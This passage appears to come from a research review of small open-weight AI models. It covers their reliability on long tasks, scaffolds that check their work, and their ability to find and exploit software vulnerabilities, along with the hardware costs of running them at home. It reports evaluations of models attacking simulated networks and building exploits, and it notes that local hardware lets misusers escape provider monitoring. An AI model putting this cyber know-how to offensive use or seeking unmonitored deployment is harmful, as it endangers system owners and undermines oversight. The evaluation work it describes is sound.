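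Ord gave up the constant-risk hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 2^(−(t/h)^k), where h is the horizon, the task length at which that chance is 50%. The risk of failure is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is lower. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On a task four times as long as the horizon, the predicted success rate is 6% with a constant risk and 20% with k = 0.6. On a task a quarter as long as the horizon, it is 84% with a constant risk and 74% with k = 0.6.

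Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we cannot tell from such a curve whether the risk falls within a task. In the example with two kinds of task, the average failure rate falls from 5% at the first step to about 2.6% at the seventeenth, although no task has become safer. The average falls because most of the runs that have not failed by then are on the easier tasks.

Running the same task repeatedly helps show whether the risk of failure changes during the task. If the risk is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is as likely as passing a two-hour task once. If the risk rises during a task, the two one-hour passes are more likely. Zhao applied this reasoning to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising risk.

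This second result is fragile. It assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, which no one can confirm from the data. In the newer release, the result disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks whose human times were measured from actual attempts, not estimated. The result could also mean that human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Applying a simple formula to a model's success on ten-minute tasks is therefore not a reliable way to predict its success on ten-hour tasks.

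### When the model already has the plan

A model can fail a long task because it plans badly or because it makes mistakes in carrying out a good plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied the second kind of failure. They first point out that small gains in reliability matter more on longer tasks. If p is the chance of getting a step right, and one error ruins the task, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

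H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If every step must succeed and steps fail independently, a model that is 95% reliable per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. At 99% reliability the length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. Two models with almost the same score on a short test can therefore differ greatly on a long one.

Sinha and colleagues tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all small enough for a home machine, on a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Each model had a list of words with a number for each. In every turn it received one word, looked up the word's number and added it to a running total. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

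All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error. Larger models completed more turns before making an error, although nearly all the models found the individual steps easy. Size therefore helped with more than knowledge or difficult reasoning.

The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, so the errors did not follow the simple formula. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, but the drop was smaller for larger models. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy further, even in larger models. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes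 when its history contains its own earlier ones.

Turning on reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In models that did not reason, removing old turns from the context also reduced the effect. Telling these models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, and majority voting only slightly increased the length of the tasks they could complete. On this task, longer reasoning was a much better use of inference compute than more samples.

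*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) helps locate the failure by measuring several parts of a repetitive task separately, using Qwen3 models of the same sizes. Inserting blocks of text into the context damaged a counter the model had to carry from step to step far more than the work within each step. This suggests leaving such counters to the scaffold, which can store them exactly.

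The running-total task is artificial, and an ordinary program could do it without error. Real tasks offer many possible actions and often let the model correct a mistake, but the scoring here gave no credit for corrections. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in three more realistic agent benchmarks, so the effect is not limited to the artificial task.

### Ten open models on longer work

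Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours, and ran each model three times per task in two scaffolds. One was a plain loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result. The other also let the model save notes, which the scaffold added to the prompt on every turn.

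On tasks longer than 30 minutes, scores in the plain loop, which include partial credit for completed subtasks, ranged from 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.90 for DeepSeek V3. Llama 3.1 8B completed 4.9% of the tasks in full, and DeepSeek V3 completed 83.2%. The table shows full success in the plain loop and partial credit in both scaffolds for the five small models and DeepSeek V3.

| Model | Full success, up to 30 min | Full success, over 30 min | Partial credit, over 30 min | Same, with notes |
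|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V3 (671 billion) | 93.3% | 83.2% | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Mistral Small is an exception to the general decline. On software tasks longer than 30 minutes, it succeeded 69.7% of the time, close to DeepSeek V3's 74.7%. Qwen3 32B succeeded 21.2% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 12.1%. Size alone does not explain these results, and training in tool use may account for some of the difference, as it did in the scaffold comparisons.

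The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to how long it is for an agent. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls. The average partial score on document tasks barely fell as tasks got longer, from 0.74 to 0.71, while on software tasks, which need more calls, it fell from 0.90 to 0.44.

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors were independent. For Qwen3 30B, they treat a long task as equal to four short ones, which gives a predicted success rate of 33%, and they observed 22%. But their long tasks take a person at least six times as long as their short ones. Using six instead of four lowers the prediction to 19%, below the observed rate. The data are therefore not enough to tell whether success falls faster than it would with independent errors.

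The scaffold with notes helped none of the ten models that Khanal and colleagues tested. Six did worse with it and four did about the same. Part of the reason may be that each run was limited to 120,000 input tokens in total, and the notes counted against that limit again on every turn. The researchers also turned off reasoning in the Qwen3 models, which probably lowered their scores on long tasks with both scaffolds.

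They recommend dividing long tasks into short ones and expect this to bring a model's success rate back to its level on short tasks, but that works only if each part is checked. Qwen3 30B succeeds on 75.8% of short tasks, so without checks it would complete four in a row only 33% of the time, about the same as its 34.3% on the longest tasks. If a scaffold could detect every failure and allow one independent retry of each failed part, the model would complete all four about 79% of the time.

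### Keeping only what has been checked

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that divides work among three roles, which can all use the same model. A manager chooses the next subtask and defines what counts as finished. An executor carries it out with a fresh context. A read-only auditor then inspects the files or the screen and reports what the executor actually completed. The manager updates its record from this report, and the scaffold discards the executor's history.

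The researchers compared this design with Claude Code, the scaffold its executor uses, on 17 game-related computer tasks, including solving puzzles and repairing game levels.

| Model | Score, Claude Code | Score, LongHorizon-Harness | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.524 | 0.733 | 10.7 million → 34.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.680 | 0.809 | 16.5 million → 11.1 million |

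Nearly all of Qwen's improvement came from six tasks on which it had scored 0.04 or less. On the other eleven, its average rose by only about 0.01. The scaffold mainly prevented complete failures, much as the simpler rules against repetition did for very small models. Qwen also used more than three times as many tokens with the scaffold, so extra compute may explain part of its gain. It does not explain the gain for Opus, which used fewer tokens with the scaffold.

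Another task in the same benchmark shows how the record helps. With Claude Code alone, Qwen recognised that a window in a network-analysis program had stopped responding, but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. With the new scaffold, the manager recorded the failure and the evidence still missing, and later executors went straight to that evidence. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

On all 114 tasks in the benchmark, Qwen's rate of full success also rose, from 51.8% to 80.7%. On a set of command-line tasks, it rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of desktop tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, it rose only from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from three of 108 tasks to nine. In the OSWorld comparison, the way the model operated the computer also changed.

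These results are consistent with the failure of the scaffold with notes. Khanal and colleagues let the model write its own notes, which could be wrong, and added them to a growing context. Ma and colleagues kept a record based on inspections and gave each executor a fresh context. A fresh context should help, because Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that a model is less likely to make new mistakes when it no longer sees its old ones. The two scaffolds also had very different budgets, with 120,000 input tokens per run for one and tens of millions of tokens per task for the other.

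However, neither model used on the 17 tasks was small. A small executor would produce more wrong work, and a small auditor would accept more of it. Ma and colleagues also found smaller gains, and some losses, on short analytical tasks. They note that an auditor can detect a wrong answer but cannot give the model an ability it lacks.

### Where a leading open model stalled

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a wider gap between open and closed models on long tasks in its cyberattack tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both far too large for a home computer.

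On 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested how far models could get in attacking a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, AISI estimates. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed closed models by five months on the narrow tasks, and on the network it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier that had not been among the leaders.

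GLM-5.2 kept pace with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and act over a long sequence. Random slips would tend to stop different runs at different steps, so a stall near one point suggests that a single step was too hard. But the published curve averages ten runs, so it doesn't show where each one stopped, and a model that plans badly could also get stuck at the same place each time.

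AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also did not try to find the best scaffold or settings for the open models, so they could probably do somewhat better than these results show. The networks had no active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than well-protected real networks.

### How much of this applies to small models?

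The best evidence on models under 40 billion parameters comes from Khanal and colleagues' tests of five models and the running-total experiment's tests of seven. Both sets of models are older than current small models such as Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer.

Other tests provide little evidence about the effect of size. Ma and colleagues list earlier results from the 114-task benchmark, in which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model completed one task and a 32-billion-parameter model built to operate computers completed none. But a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same scaffold also completed only one, so the tasks were too hard for models of any of these sizes.

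Benchmarks with longer tasks often leave out small models. In *AUTOLAB*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models between 2 and 12 hours to improve working but slow programs and other technical projects. They excluded open models below 200 billion parameters because the benchmark was too difficult. Among the models they tested, repeated measuring and editing predicted the final score better than the quality of the first attempt did. Some otherwise strong models stopped early or used up their time without a valid result. A scaffold might make a small model keep going, but the study does not show whether its later attempts would be better.

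ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) includes 134 tasks that each allow at least 12 hours of work, and tests five leading models. Their average scores kept rising over time when they received detailed feedback, and one continuous attempt did better than several independent restarts. These tasks record the best result so far, so a later mistake does not erase earlier progress, and errors compound much less than in a 32-step attack where each step depends on the one before.

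None of these studies tested a current small model on many-hour tasks with reasoning turned on, a large token budget and independent checks of each part. Without such a test, nobody can say how much a better scaffold could reduce a large model's lead on long tasks.

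## What did small models achieve in finding software vulnerabilities?

Small open models can recognise some serious software flaws when a scaffold gives them the relevant code. They also report many flaws that do not exist. Much larger models are still better at finding subtle flaws and turning flaws into working attacks.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a program or computer. Finding one involves scanning a large body of code for places worth examining, detecting the flaw in one of them, and separating real flaws from false alarms (triage). An attacker then needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw.

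On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and reported that it had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic limited access to selected industry partners and open-source developers so that they could secure important systems before similar models became widely available. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, responded by testing much cheaper models. Its founder, Fort, concluded in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that a company's lasting advantage in this field comes from "the system, not the model". The debate that followed has produced the fullest public test of that claim.

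### Recognising a flaw in isolated code

Fort extracted the functions containing two flaws that Anthropic had showcased and asked eight models to assess the code. Each model answered in a single reply, without tools. All eight recognised the simpler flaw, which was in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them was gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token.

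Only gpt-oss-120b fully recovered the subtler flaw, which was in OpenBSD. It has 5.1 billion active parameters but 120 billion in total, so it is not a small model. Three of the other open models fit on one consumer machine. Fort gave a B+ to Gemma 4 31B, a C to gpt-oss-20b and an F to Qwen3 32B, which labeled the code secure.

Large closed models also had mixed results on this flaw. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models hunt the* describes a parallel study by the company Vidoc Security, in which Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 found it in none.

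Rankings also changed from task to task. Fort showed more than 25 models a harmless piece of code that resembles a common flaw. gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B correctly judged it safe, while gpt-oss-120b and many large closed models reported a vulnerability.

### False alarms on the corrected code

After Fort published these results, a reader gave gpt-oss-20b the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six of the models three times on each version. They found the real flaw every time, but wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right in every run. Qwen3 32B correctly found no vulnerability in the corrected code in two of its three runs, and gpt-oss-20b in none.

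False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. If one function in a hundred is flawed, and a model flags that function and two thirds of the sound ones, only about 1.5% of its reports are correct. The false-alarm rate may be lower on ordinary code than on the corrected function, which closely resembles the flawed one. But a model that flagged everything would also have passed the original test, which included only the flawed version. *Mythos*, by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, similarly argues that finding a known flaw again means little without a false-alarm rate.

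The tests also gave the models a lot of help. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by an author with a background in penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into systems), notes that the prompts hinted at what to look for and that AISLE had a commercial interest in the conclusion. Fort himself wrote that the tests did not show that open models could discover the FreeBSD flaw and build a working attack on their own.

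In a test with less help, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* gave five models the whole file containing the subtler flaw and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. None gave a completely correct answer in eight attempts. Qwen3.6-Plus came closest, naming the right function in all eight but making it the main finding only once.

Three of Semgrep's five models were leading closed ones, so small size cannot explain the failures. The failures suggest that the preparation Fort supplied would have mattered for large models too. This supports his view that the system is important, but it also means his first tests measured how well models analyse code after someone else has found the right place to look.

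### Scanning a whole operating system

AISLE next built a scanner that had to locate the vulnerable code itself. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes it as a simple program that examines every file in a codebase separately. For each file, a model writes a short briefing, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings over several rounds, using a tool to search the rest of the code. The scanner does not run the software it examines.

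Fort first tried it on the 1,653-line file with the known FreeBSD flaw. The table compares the results with those for the isolated function. Each model had three runs per test.

| Model | Function: flaw found | Function: corrected code cleared | Scanner: flaw found | Scanner: corrected code cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

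With the scanner, gpt-oss-20b raised no false alarms on the corrected code, but it missed the real flaw once. Triage probably explains much of this change, since it discards weak findings and will sometimes discard a correct one. Three runs are too few to measure the rate of false alarms or missed flaws well.

Fort then scanned the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code, and the scan took ten hours. It used gpt-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. That model is closed, so the scan is only indirect evidence about open models.

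Hundreds of findings survived the automatic triage. Fort ranked them by confidence and reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. He reports that "a number of these" were real but gives no count, so the scan's overall false-alarm rate is unknown. He lists two bugs in one component as confirmed, but describes the maintainer confirming only one. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating another bug, about 26 years old, when he published.

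Fort also tested other models on the older bug, which no one had reported before. In the same file, gpt-oss-20b found it in all three runs and Qwen3 32B in two. But the choice of bug favoured small models, because it became known only after a small model had found it.

AISLE's scanner, *nano-analyzer*, did much worse on flaws that AISLE had found by other means. It reliably detected only a handful of 15 such flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. According to its documentation, the scanner will probably miss flaws that depend on how several files interact.

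AISLE has better outside confirmation for its commercial system. Fort reports in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* that FreeBSD credited the company with the discoveries behind three of the eight security advisories it issued in April 2026. He does not name the models used, so these discoveries are not evidence of what small models can do.

### How many reports were real?

In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside researcher, clearbluejar, supplied the missing count for two small open models by running AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw. The researcher, who sells a course on this kind of work, checked the results against the code.

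With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner reported 30 vulnerabilities, of which only one was a real defect. It was not the known flaw, which Gemma had dismissed after hallucinating a safety check that was not in the code. The run with gpt-oss-20b produced 21 reports and also missed the known flaw, because its triage rounds gave conflicting results.

Both misses were partly bad luck. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 later scans of the same file, and gpt-oss-20b's triage kept it in 11 of 14 further tries. A single run can therefore badly understate what a small model can detect. Repeating the scan recovers missed flaws, as repeated sampling does elsewhere, but it does not remove false reports.

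clearbluejar then added one more check, which asked the same model whether an attacker could actually reach each supposed flaw. This cut Gemma's 30 reports to five and gpt-oss-20b's 21 to four. The known flaw was not among Gemma's 30 reports, so clearbluejar tested it separately, and the check kept it five times out of five. Since only one of the 30 was real, at most one of the remaining five can be. The check saved a reviewer a lot of work, but most of the reports were still wrong.

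Mythos Preview's reports have been far more accurate. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by*, outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of the model's 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects and judged 1,726 (90.8%) to be real. The reviewed cases may not be typical of the rest. The two accuracy figures also come from different code and different scaffolds. Anthropic's scaffold let the model run the software to test suspected bugs, which AISLE's scanner cannot do, so some of the difference in accuracy comes from the scaffold rather than the model.

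### Comparisons that vary the scaffold or the model

Researchers in this field have paid little attention to small models. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) cites a survey in which only around a quarter of the papers tested local or small models. Much of the evidence therefore comes from companies and individual security researchers.

Some of the broader claims rest on results from large models. Provos argues in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* that finding vulnerabilities depends on how software organises the model's work and does not require a frontier model. But his main result, rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, as Nohl points out in *Beyond Fable*.

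Nohl tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that runs on a laptop. On two web applications it produced 49 and 34 findings, compared with 43 and 26 for Claude Opus 4.6. These are raw counts, so false alarms could account for some of the difference. A Claude model divided the review into small steps for Qwen and combined the results.

Dividing the work helped the larger model more. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 22 findings to 43 on one of the applications, while a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters went from 12 to 17. If the extra findings were real, this would fit the view that scaffolds multiply abilities a model already has.

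*How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* separates the two influences more clearly. In May 2026, Iozzo compared five open models with Claude Opus 4.7 on four versions of one well-known flaw, some of them deliberately hard to read. In the ordinary Claude Code scaffold, the open models generally did much worse than Opus on the harder versions. A scaffold designed for finding vulnerabilities closed most of the gap.

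The exception was GLM-5.1, which matched Opus on every measure. It has the same base model as GLM-5, which fell behind, so the difference came from further training. Iozzo concludes that this training matters more than a model's architecture. His results support Fort on the value of a good scaffold, but they also show that changing a model's weights can bring some of the same gains. All five open models were far too large to run on a home computer. The flaw was self-contained, so the comparison did not test searching through a large codebase.

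Mythos's results on whole codebases are also mixed. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that Firefox's developers credited it with finding 271 of the 423 security flaws they fixed in April 2026. In the file-transfer program cURL, it found only one minor flaw, after other AI scanners, including AISLE's, had found a dozen or more. Those scanners may have already found the easier flaws.

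An open-weight model beat Mythos at finding one class of flaw in web applications. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranks Mythos 15th of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws found. The open-weight model found more of the flaws, and a higher proportion of its reports were correct. But Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method from the others, and Mythos was looking for many classes of flaw at once.

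### Which stages still need a stronger model?

Cheap models are good enough for a broad first scan for flaws visible within one file. A scaffold can make them read every file, so they don't have to choose where to look, and repeated runs find some of the flaws they miss. Include Security's *Web App Pentesting in the AI Era* (2026) gives a practising tester's view that both large and small models can add real value to a security review, which is a weaker claim than saying they can replace the reviewer.

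Small models reliably recognise simple flaws in a short piece of code, but none of the three that Fort tested found the subtle one. Detection also depends on the model, even when the scaffold stays the same. On the OpenSSL flaw that AISLE's scanner detected most reliably, gpt-5.4 succeeded in three out of three runs and gpt-5.4-nano in one.

Small models are weakest at triage when they work through a whole codebase, and this is also where the scaffold has helped most. Someone with a small model and AISLE's scanner still needs a stronger model or a skilled person to separate real vulnerabilities from false reports. A defender can publish a fix only after this, so a long list of mostly false reports may take up more of maintainers' time than it saves.

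Frontier models have their clearest advantage in exploitation. Fort asked seven models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw and graded all their answers B or better. None found Mythos's solution to the main practical obstacle, and he did not test the alternatives they proposed. On ExploitBench, which measures how far models get in building working attacks on a browser component, Mythos reached the highest level on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5, another leading closed model, did so on one or two. A small model would probably trail Mythos by more than GPT-5.5 did.

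Combining models may narrow this gap a little. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) tests models on ten penetration-testing scenarios with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. To get a perfect score, a model must find and exploit the vulnerability unaided. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 overall, but it approached the scenarios differently, so the two together covered more than either alone. Both are large models, though, and UK AISI found that even leading open models fell further behind on long simulated attacks than on narrow tasks.

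## What does it cost to run a small model this way, and who can afford it?

Someone who already owns a suitable graphics card can run a small model for less than a dollar of electricity per million tokens. Buying the card costs much more, and the fastest gaming card now sells for several times its launch price. On many tasks, though, the computing costs less than paying people to check the results.

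### Memory and speed at home

A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 GB of memory at 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter. The stored results for earlier tokens add about 0.25 GB per thousand tokens of context, based on Sadhukhan and colleagues' figure for a Qwen3 model of similar size. At 32,000 tokens, the total is about 23 GB, which only just fits on a 24 GB card. A 32 GB card has room for about 68,000 tokens.

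The speed of a single answer depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read its memory. The hardware has to read all the active weights for each new token, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

At a memory bandwidth of 1,000 GB/s, a dense model with 30 billion parameters can generate at most 67 tokens a second, because the hardware reads 15 GB for each token. For a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, it reads 1.5 GB per token, which gives a limit of about 670. The hardware also reads the stored results for earlier tokens, so with 32,000 tokens in context the dense model's limit falls to 43 tokens a second.

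Real speeds are lower. The anonymous blog Intelligibberish (2026) lists speeds for Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has a bandwidth of about 1,000 GB/s. Gemma 4 31B, a dense model, generates about 30 tokens a second, roughly half its limit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 3 billion active parameters, generates 100 to 120, less than a fifth of its limit. A likely reason for Qwen's larger shortfall is that some delays are the same for every token, so they take up a larger share of the time when there are fewer weights to read. At 30 tokens a second, filling the 262,144 tokens that Qwen recommends for long tasks would take almost two and a half hours.

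### Why many samples cost less than one long chain

When a user samples several answers at once, the hardware can read the weights once and use them to produce the next token of every answer. This is called batching. A single chain of reasoning can't benefit from it, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Suppose a user with a 32 GB card and a bandwidth of 1,000 GB/s generates 40,000 tokens with the dense model, either as one long chain or as eight separate answers of 5,000 tokens each. In both cases, the stored results grow from nothing to 10 GB, so the hardware reads an average of 20 GB per step, which takes 0.02 seconds. The chain takes 40,000 steps, or about 13 minutes. Generating the eight answers in parallel takes 5,000 steps, or less than two minutes.

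Larger batches save more until the card runs out of memory or the processor can't do the arithmetic fast enough. Mixture-of-experts models benefit less from small batches, because different answers use different experts. If a model picks 8 of its 128 experts at random for each token, generating eight answers together uses about 52 experts at each step. The hardware then reads 6.5 times as many expert weights as it would for one answer, to produce eight times as many tokens.

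Published batch speeds can be misleading. Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown* (2026) cites a test by the rental company RunPod in which an RTX 5090 produced 5,841 tokens a second while handling eight requests at once. That is about 730 steps a second on a card with about 1,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth, so the card can't have read more than 2.5 GB from memory per step. A dense model with 30 billion parameters would be several times slower.

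### Buying, renting or paying per token

The RTX 5090, with 32 GB of memory, is the obvious card for a model of this size. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* reports that sellers now ask as much as $12,000 for it, against a launch price of $1,999. Spider's Web's *Sprawdziłem ceny GeForce RTX 5090. Przeraziłem się* (2026) found a typical price in Poland of about 36,000 zł, or roughly $10,000. Both attribute the increases to AI data centres, which are taking up much of the memory chip supply. The card is also in short supply. TechRadar's *Can Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU get even more expensive?* reports that a laptop maker's confirmed orders for the mobile version were being cut, although Nvidia denies having discontinued the card.

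The next card down, the RTX 5080, costs about $2,000 but has only 16 GB of memory. After loading 15 GB of weights, it would have room for about 4,000 tokens, and the 16.8 GB version of Muse Glimmer wouldn't fit. Two of these cards would provide 32 GB for about $4,000, if the software splits the model between them.

A home user's hourly cost is the price of the card divided by the hours it is used, plus the cost of electricity. The table assumes a computer that draws 600 watts, electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, and a card that lasts three years and then has no resale value. It uses the average speeds from the batching example, 50 tokens a second for one chain and 400 in total for eight answers generated at once. An RTX 5090 would reach these speeds at a little over half its theoretical limit.

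| Card and use | Cost per hour | One chain, per million tokens | Eight answers at once, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already owned, electricity only | $0.12 | $0.67 | $0.08 |
| $10,000, running day and night | $0.50 | $2.78 | $0.35 |
| $10,000, four hours a day | $2.40 | $13.35 | $1.67 |
| $2,000 (launch price), four hours a day | $0.58 | $3.20 | $0.40 |

Renting a similar card is cheaper than buying one if the rent is below the hourly cost in the table. For a $10,000 card, that means rent under $2.40 an hour for someone who would use it four hours a day, or under $0.50 for someone who would run it day and night.

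Paying a hosting company per token is often cheaper still, because the company can batch requests from many customers. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) expect companies to charge little more for open-weight models than the hardware costs them, because anyone can host the same model and compete on price. At today's card prices, few people would save money by buying a card just to run a small model. They may still want one for privacy, and someone planning misuse may want one because no company can monitor or block what they run on it.

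### Why two runs of the same length can differ 70-fold in price

AISI calculated the cost of its simulated network attacks at the prices the models' developers advertised in July 2026. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

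These totals combine tokens with very different prices. Companies charge more for output than for input, because a model can process many input tokens at once but writes output tokens one at a time. They charge least for cached input, which is text whose processing results they have kept from an earlier request. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so most of its tokens are cached input.

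*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down how many tokens an agent uses on software tasks at low reasoning effort, and what they cost at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model.

| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| New input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

An output token cost about 5 times as much as a new input token and 50 times as much as a cached one. Two runs with the same total number of tokens can therefore have very different costs if one produces more output or reuses less of its input.

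If 3% of a 100-million-token run is output, a small dense model generating 50 tokens a second at home would need about 17 hours to produce it, plus some time to process new input. The electricity would cost about $2, more than the $1.19 for DeepSeek's far larger model.

AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. This makes the price comparison fair, but it leaves out harder tasks, where a cheaper model may need many tries or never succeed.

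### Cost per success

If each try costs c and succeeds with probability p, a user needs 1/p tries on average, so the expected cost per success is c/p. If checking each answer costs v, it becomes

(c + v) / p.

The table compares two hypothetical models under three kinds of checking. The small model costs $0.01 per try and succeeds 2% of the time, and the large one costs $0.30 per try and succeeds 40% of the time. About 5,000 tokens cost one cent when run in a batch on a $10,000 card used four hours a day. In the last row, software tests accept every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and a person reviews only the answers that pass.

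| Kind of checking | Small model, per success | Large model, per success |
|---|---|---|
| Free and perfect | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| A person reviews every answer, at $2 each | $100.50 | $5.75 |
| Tests first, then a $2 review | $7.40 | $2.90 |

The small model is cheaper only when checking its answers costs almost nothing. With a perfect check, the large model is the better choice once each check costs more than about half a cent.

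Checking results can take a lot of reviewer time. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes a search for software flaws by the researchers who created the CyberGym benchmark. The search produced 759 crashes, and manual review confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, or one for every 84 crashes. If each crash took 15 minutes to review, a reviewer would spend 21 hours per confirmed flaw. Automatic filtering can reduce this time, as only 35 of the crashes still occurred in the latest versions of the software. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* adds that a team also has to remove duplicates and track each flaw after finding it.

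A model can also have a low cost per success but rarely succeed. In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, DeepSeek V4 Flash found real flaws for $0.02 each, compared with $0.44 for Claude Opus 5. But it found only 6.7% of the known flaws, while Opus found 58.8%. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes the same success rate on every problem.

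Redwood Research found a similar selection effect for task length. Among completed tasks, longer ones did not cost more relative to human labour. But models completed far fewer long tasks, and the ones they completed were probably the cheaper ones.

### How soon does frontier performance reach a home computer?

In August 2025, Somala and Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI estimated that models running on one top gaming graphics card match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. In their data, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on a broad index of benchmarks in December 2024, and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 53 less than eight months later. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the Qwen model still scored 71% to o1's 75%. Somala and Emberson warn that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be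 somewhat longer.

This remains Epoch AI's latest estimate for consumer hardware. Its newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, which it says have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On cyber tasks the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch's *Open-weight models* page.

The 2025 estimate assumed that the card cost less than $2,500. That amount now buys a card with half the memory, so the lag has probably grown for someone on a fixed budget, even if it has not grown for the same card.

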